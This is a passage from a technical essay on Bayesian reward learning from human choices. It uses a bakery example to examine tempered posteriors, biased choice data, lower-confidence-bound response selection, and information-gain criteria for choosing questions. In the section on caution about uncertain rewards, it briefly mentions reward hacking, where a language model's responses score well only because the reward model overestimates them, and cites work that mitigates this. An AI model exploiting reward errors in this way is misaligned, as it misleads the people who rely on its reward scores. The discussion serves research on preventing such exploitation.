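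No published experiment seems to have applied loss calibration to a reward posterior, so its value there can only be inferred from the earlier sections. It has two likely drawbacks. Each update of the action would require finding a new policy, the computationally demanding step that QVIRL avoids. The utility term would also shift probability towards rewards under which the current policy does well, whereas a designer worried about mistakes would want the opposite.

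### The outcome that nobody observes

The baker could fit a Gibbs posterior to the decision loss because each day's demand showed what every possible order would have cost. The equivalent loss for a policy is the return it gives up under the true reward, so computing it requires knowing that reward. People's choices are evidence about the true reward, but interpreting them requires the choice model, which may be wrong.

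Suppose customers would, on reflection, value white bread over rye by 0.5, but the rye stands by the door, which adds 1.5 to its appeal. With $\beta=1$, they choose as if rye were better by 1, so 73.1% of them buy it. The reward posterior concentrates on a gap of 1 in favour of rye. Changing $\beta$ rescales this gap, and tempering widens the posterior around it.

A Gibbs posterior with a proper score on the same choices does no better. Under any proper score, the best forecast of whether a customer will buy rye is 73.1%, so the posterior settles on a reward that implies 73.1%. Testing that reward on next month's sales would confirm it. Safe Bayes would choose the learning rate whose posterior best predicts further choices, including their bias. These conclusions follow from how scoring rules work, and the collapse at every fixed $\beta$ in Horter and colleagues' experiment is consistent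 with them.

Scoring choices directly is right when the aim is to predict them, as it is for a baker who cares only about sales. It causes problems when choices are used as evidence of something else, such as how much people enjoy the bread at home. *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference* cites Freedman's warning that the parameters of a wrong model may be meaningless except as descriptive statistics. A reward function fitted to biased choices likewise only describes those choices, and a robot that maximizes it will reproduce the bias.

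Better data can sometimes reveal the true gap. If the baker swaps the loaves so that white stands by the door, the apparent gap becomes −2 and only 11.9% of customers buy rye. Averaging the two apparent gaps gives −0.5, which is the true gap. This works because the baker knows that position matters and can vary it. Averaging would not remove a bias that is the same in every sale, such as the smell of fresh rye.

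The baker could also telephone 20 customers a week later. Suppose 13 say they would rather have had white. Pooled with the thousand sales at equal weight, these answers change almost nothing. If the baker gives the sales a learning rate of $\eta$, the combined evidence favours white when

$$13+269\eta>7+731\eta,$$

or when $\eta$ is below about 0.013. Here tempering does change the answer, because there is a second source of evidence for the posterior to move towards. But at that rate the thousand sales count as fewer than 13 answers, so it would be better to use the calls to estimate the effect of the shelf. Alexopoulos and Demiris chose their learning rate in a similar spirit, using places where they knew that the policy had no effect. In reward learning, careful judgments on a small sample could play this part. The idea is plausible, but no experiment here tests it.

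### Caution about uncertain rewards

Tempering has a clearer role when the designer penalizes uncertainty. A system often samples several responses to a prompt from a language model and picks the one with the highest estimated reward, $\hat r$. Some responses score well only because the reward model overestimates them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) therefore ranks responses by a lower confidence bound, $\hat r-\lambda\alpha$, where $\alpha$ measures uncertainty about the response's reward and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution.

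Several Bayesian reward models can supply this uncertainty. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes models that apply a Laplace approximation to a small set of added weights and use the resulting uncertainty to limit exploitation of reward errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model to separate randomness in people's preferences from uncertainty about the model's final weights.

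Suppose one response has an estimated reward of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and another has 1.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With $\lambda=1$, the lower bounds are 1.7 and 1.6, so the system picks the first response. Tempering with $\eta=0.25$ doubles both standard deviations in large samples, so the bounds become 1.4 and 1.5 and the system picks the second. Setting $\lambda=2$ without tempering gives the same bounds. For this purpose, $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are largely interchangeable, so tempering adds little unless the designer has a separate reason for it, such as repeated answers from the same people.

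Such bounds are also limited by the choice data. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for evaluating uncertainty-aware reward models, aims for bounds that are well calibrated to the true preference probabilities. In the bakery, those are the probabilities that customers buy rye, so a perfectly calibrated model would give a narrow interval around the wrong gap. Caution helps when there are too few comparisons, but not when they are all biased in the same direction.

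### Choosing the next question

A designer who can ask people questions usually picks the one with the largest *expected information gain*, the average KL divergence from the current reward posterior to the updated one:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(Q)=\sum_{y}p(y\mid Q)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(r\mid y,Q)\,\|\,p(r)\big).$$

Here $y$ is the answer to question $Q$. The quantity equals the mutual information between the answer and the reward, and it is high for questions where plausible reward functions assign high probability to different answers. If the baker thinks the gap is equally likely to be 1 in favour of rye or 1 in favour of white, one customer's choice has an expected information gain of 0.16 bits at $\beta=1$ but only 0.04 bits at $\beta=0.5$, so using the wrong $\beta$ also gives the wrong value for a question.

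Approximation error affects these calculations. When Bajgar and colleagues used each method's posterior to choose starting points for new demonstrations in their grids, QVIRL did nearly as well as ValueWalk, but AVRIL stopped improving after ten queries. The benefit of a posterior was less clear when the set of demonstrations was fixed. In two Atari games, QVIRL was only competitive with IQ-Learn, which produces a single estimate.

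An informative question may not improve a decision. Suppose the baker thinks a regular is equally likely to prefer round or square loaves, but owns only round tins. A reliable answer would give one bit of information without changing what the baker does. The baker is also 90% sure that the regular would enjoy walnuts. Adding them gains 1 if so, but loses 20 if the regular hates walnuts and stops coming. Without asking, the baker leaves them out, for an expected gain of 0. Asking gives only 0.47 bits, but it lets the baker add walnuts only if the regular would enjoy them, which raises the expected gain to 0.9.

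*Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (Huang, Acerbi and colleagues, 2024) calls this increase the *expected decision utility gain* and, drawing on loss-calibrated inference, uses it to train a network to choose experiments. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (Go, Qian and Yoon, 2026) proves that, when constraints depend on only some directions of the parameters, the gradient of its design objective does not depend on the other directions. For rewards, *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) lets the designer define when two reward functions count as alike and chooses questions based on that definition.

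All of these compute the value of a question from the assumed model. If the walnut answer is polite rather than honest, the calculated gain of 0.9 is wrong, and changing the criterion will not reveal the error.

### Information gain without a belief

Information gain has a clear meaning only if there is a joint probability distribution over rewards and answers. If a Gibbs posterior is only a decision rule, in the sense of McAlinn and Takanashi, the KL divergence measures how far an answer would move the rule, not how much anyone would learn about the person's values.

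This applies even to tempered choice data. Tempering the plant's normal likelihood gave another valid likelihood, with more noise, but tempering the likelihood for two-way choices does not if the reward gap can take any value. The probabilities of the two answers would have to be $k_A P^{\eta}$ and $k_B(1-P)^{\eta}$, for constants $k_A$ and $k_B$, and sum to 1 at every gap. At very large gaps in either direction, $P$ approaches 1 or 0, so both constants must equal 1. At a gap of zero, the sum is then $2\times0.5^{\eta}$, which is 1.32 for $\eta=0.6$ and equals 1 only when $\eta=1$, meaning no tempering.

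Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, propose a replacement, the *Gibbs expected information gain*. It keeps the KL divergence but changes the weights on the possible answers. For a tempered two-way choice,

$$\mathrm{GEIG}(Q)=\sum_{y}\frac{Z_y}{\sum_{y'}Z_{y'}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\eta(r\mid y,Q)\,\|\,\pi(r)\big),\qquad Z_y=\int\pi(r)\,P(y\mid r,Q)^{\eta}\,dr .$$

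At $\eta=1$, the weights are the predicted probabilities of the answers and the formula is the ordinary information gain. At other values, the weights express how much the designer trusts each answer and need not match anyone's predicted probabilities. In the loaf example, $\eta=0.6$ lowers the gain from 0.16 to 0.06 bits. As $\eta$ approaches zero, so does the gain, because the designer learns almost nothing from the answers.

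Barlas and colleagues tested the method on one problem close to reward learning, inferring a simulated person's preferences from ten choices between pairs of baskets. Tempering with $\eta=0.6$ gave low prediction error when the model was right, when the data contained outliers and when the noise had the wrong distribution. This is encouraging, but all three cases concern noise, and none involves a person who consistently prefers the worse basket.

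Their other test problems show the method's drawbacks. In a drug-dosing problem, the generalized method did worse than ordinary Bayesian design when the model was right, and with $\eta=0.2$ the tempered version's predictions got worse as misspecified data accumulated. Designers also have to choose the learning rate before they have any data, and there is no established rule for choosing it. The framework can weight outcomes by trust for any utility, so a designer could replace the KL divergence with the gain in decision utility, but Barlas and colleagues test only the information-based version.

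*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a more specific fault, that people teaching a robot attend to some features and neglect others. A person showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to someone. An ordinary reward posterior then contains confident errors about the neglected features, and the robot has to use its first questions to correct them. Their method keeps the posterior for the features that people taught well, makes it flat for the neglected ones, and concentrates it near zero for irrelevant ones. Flattening amounts to a learning rate of zero for the neglected features, although the paper doesn't describe it that way.

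With few questions, this prior did up to 30.8% better in simulation than standard active learning. The robot also told people which features to focus on when answering. In a user study, the prior and these explanations each significantly improved the recovered reward, and combining them improved it further.

The explanations are the more interesting part here because they try to improve the choices before any inference takes place. But the likelihood gives each feature its own $\beta$ and sets $\beta$ to zero for every feature outside the explanation, which adds the assumption that people ignore those features completely. If someone still pays some attention to the laptop while judging the distance to a person, the inference will attribute the laptop's effect on their choice to the distance.
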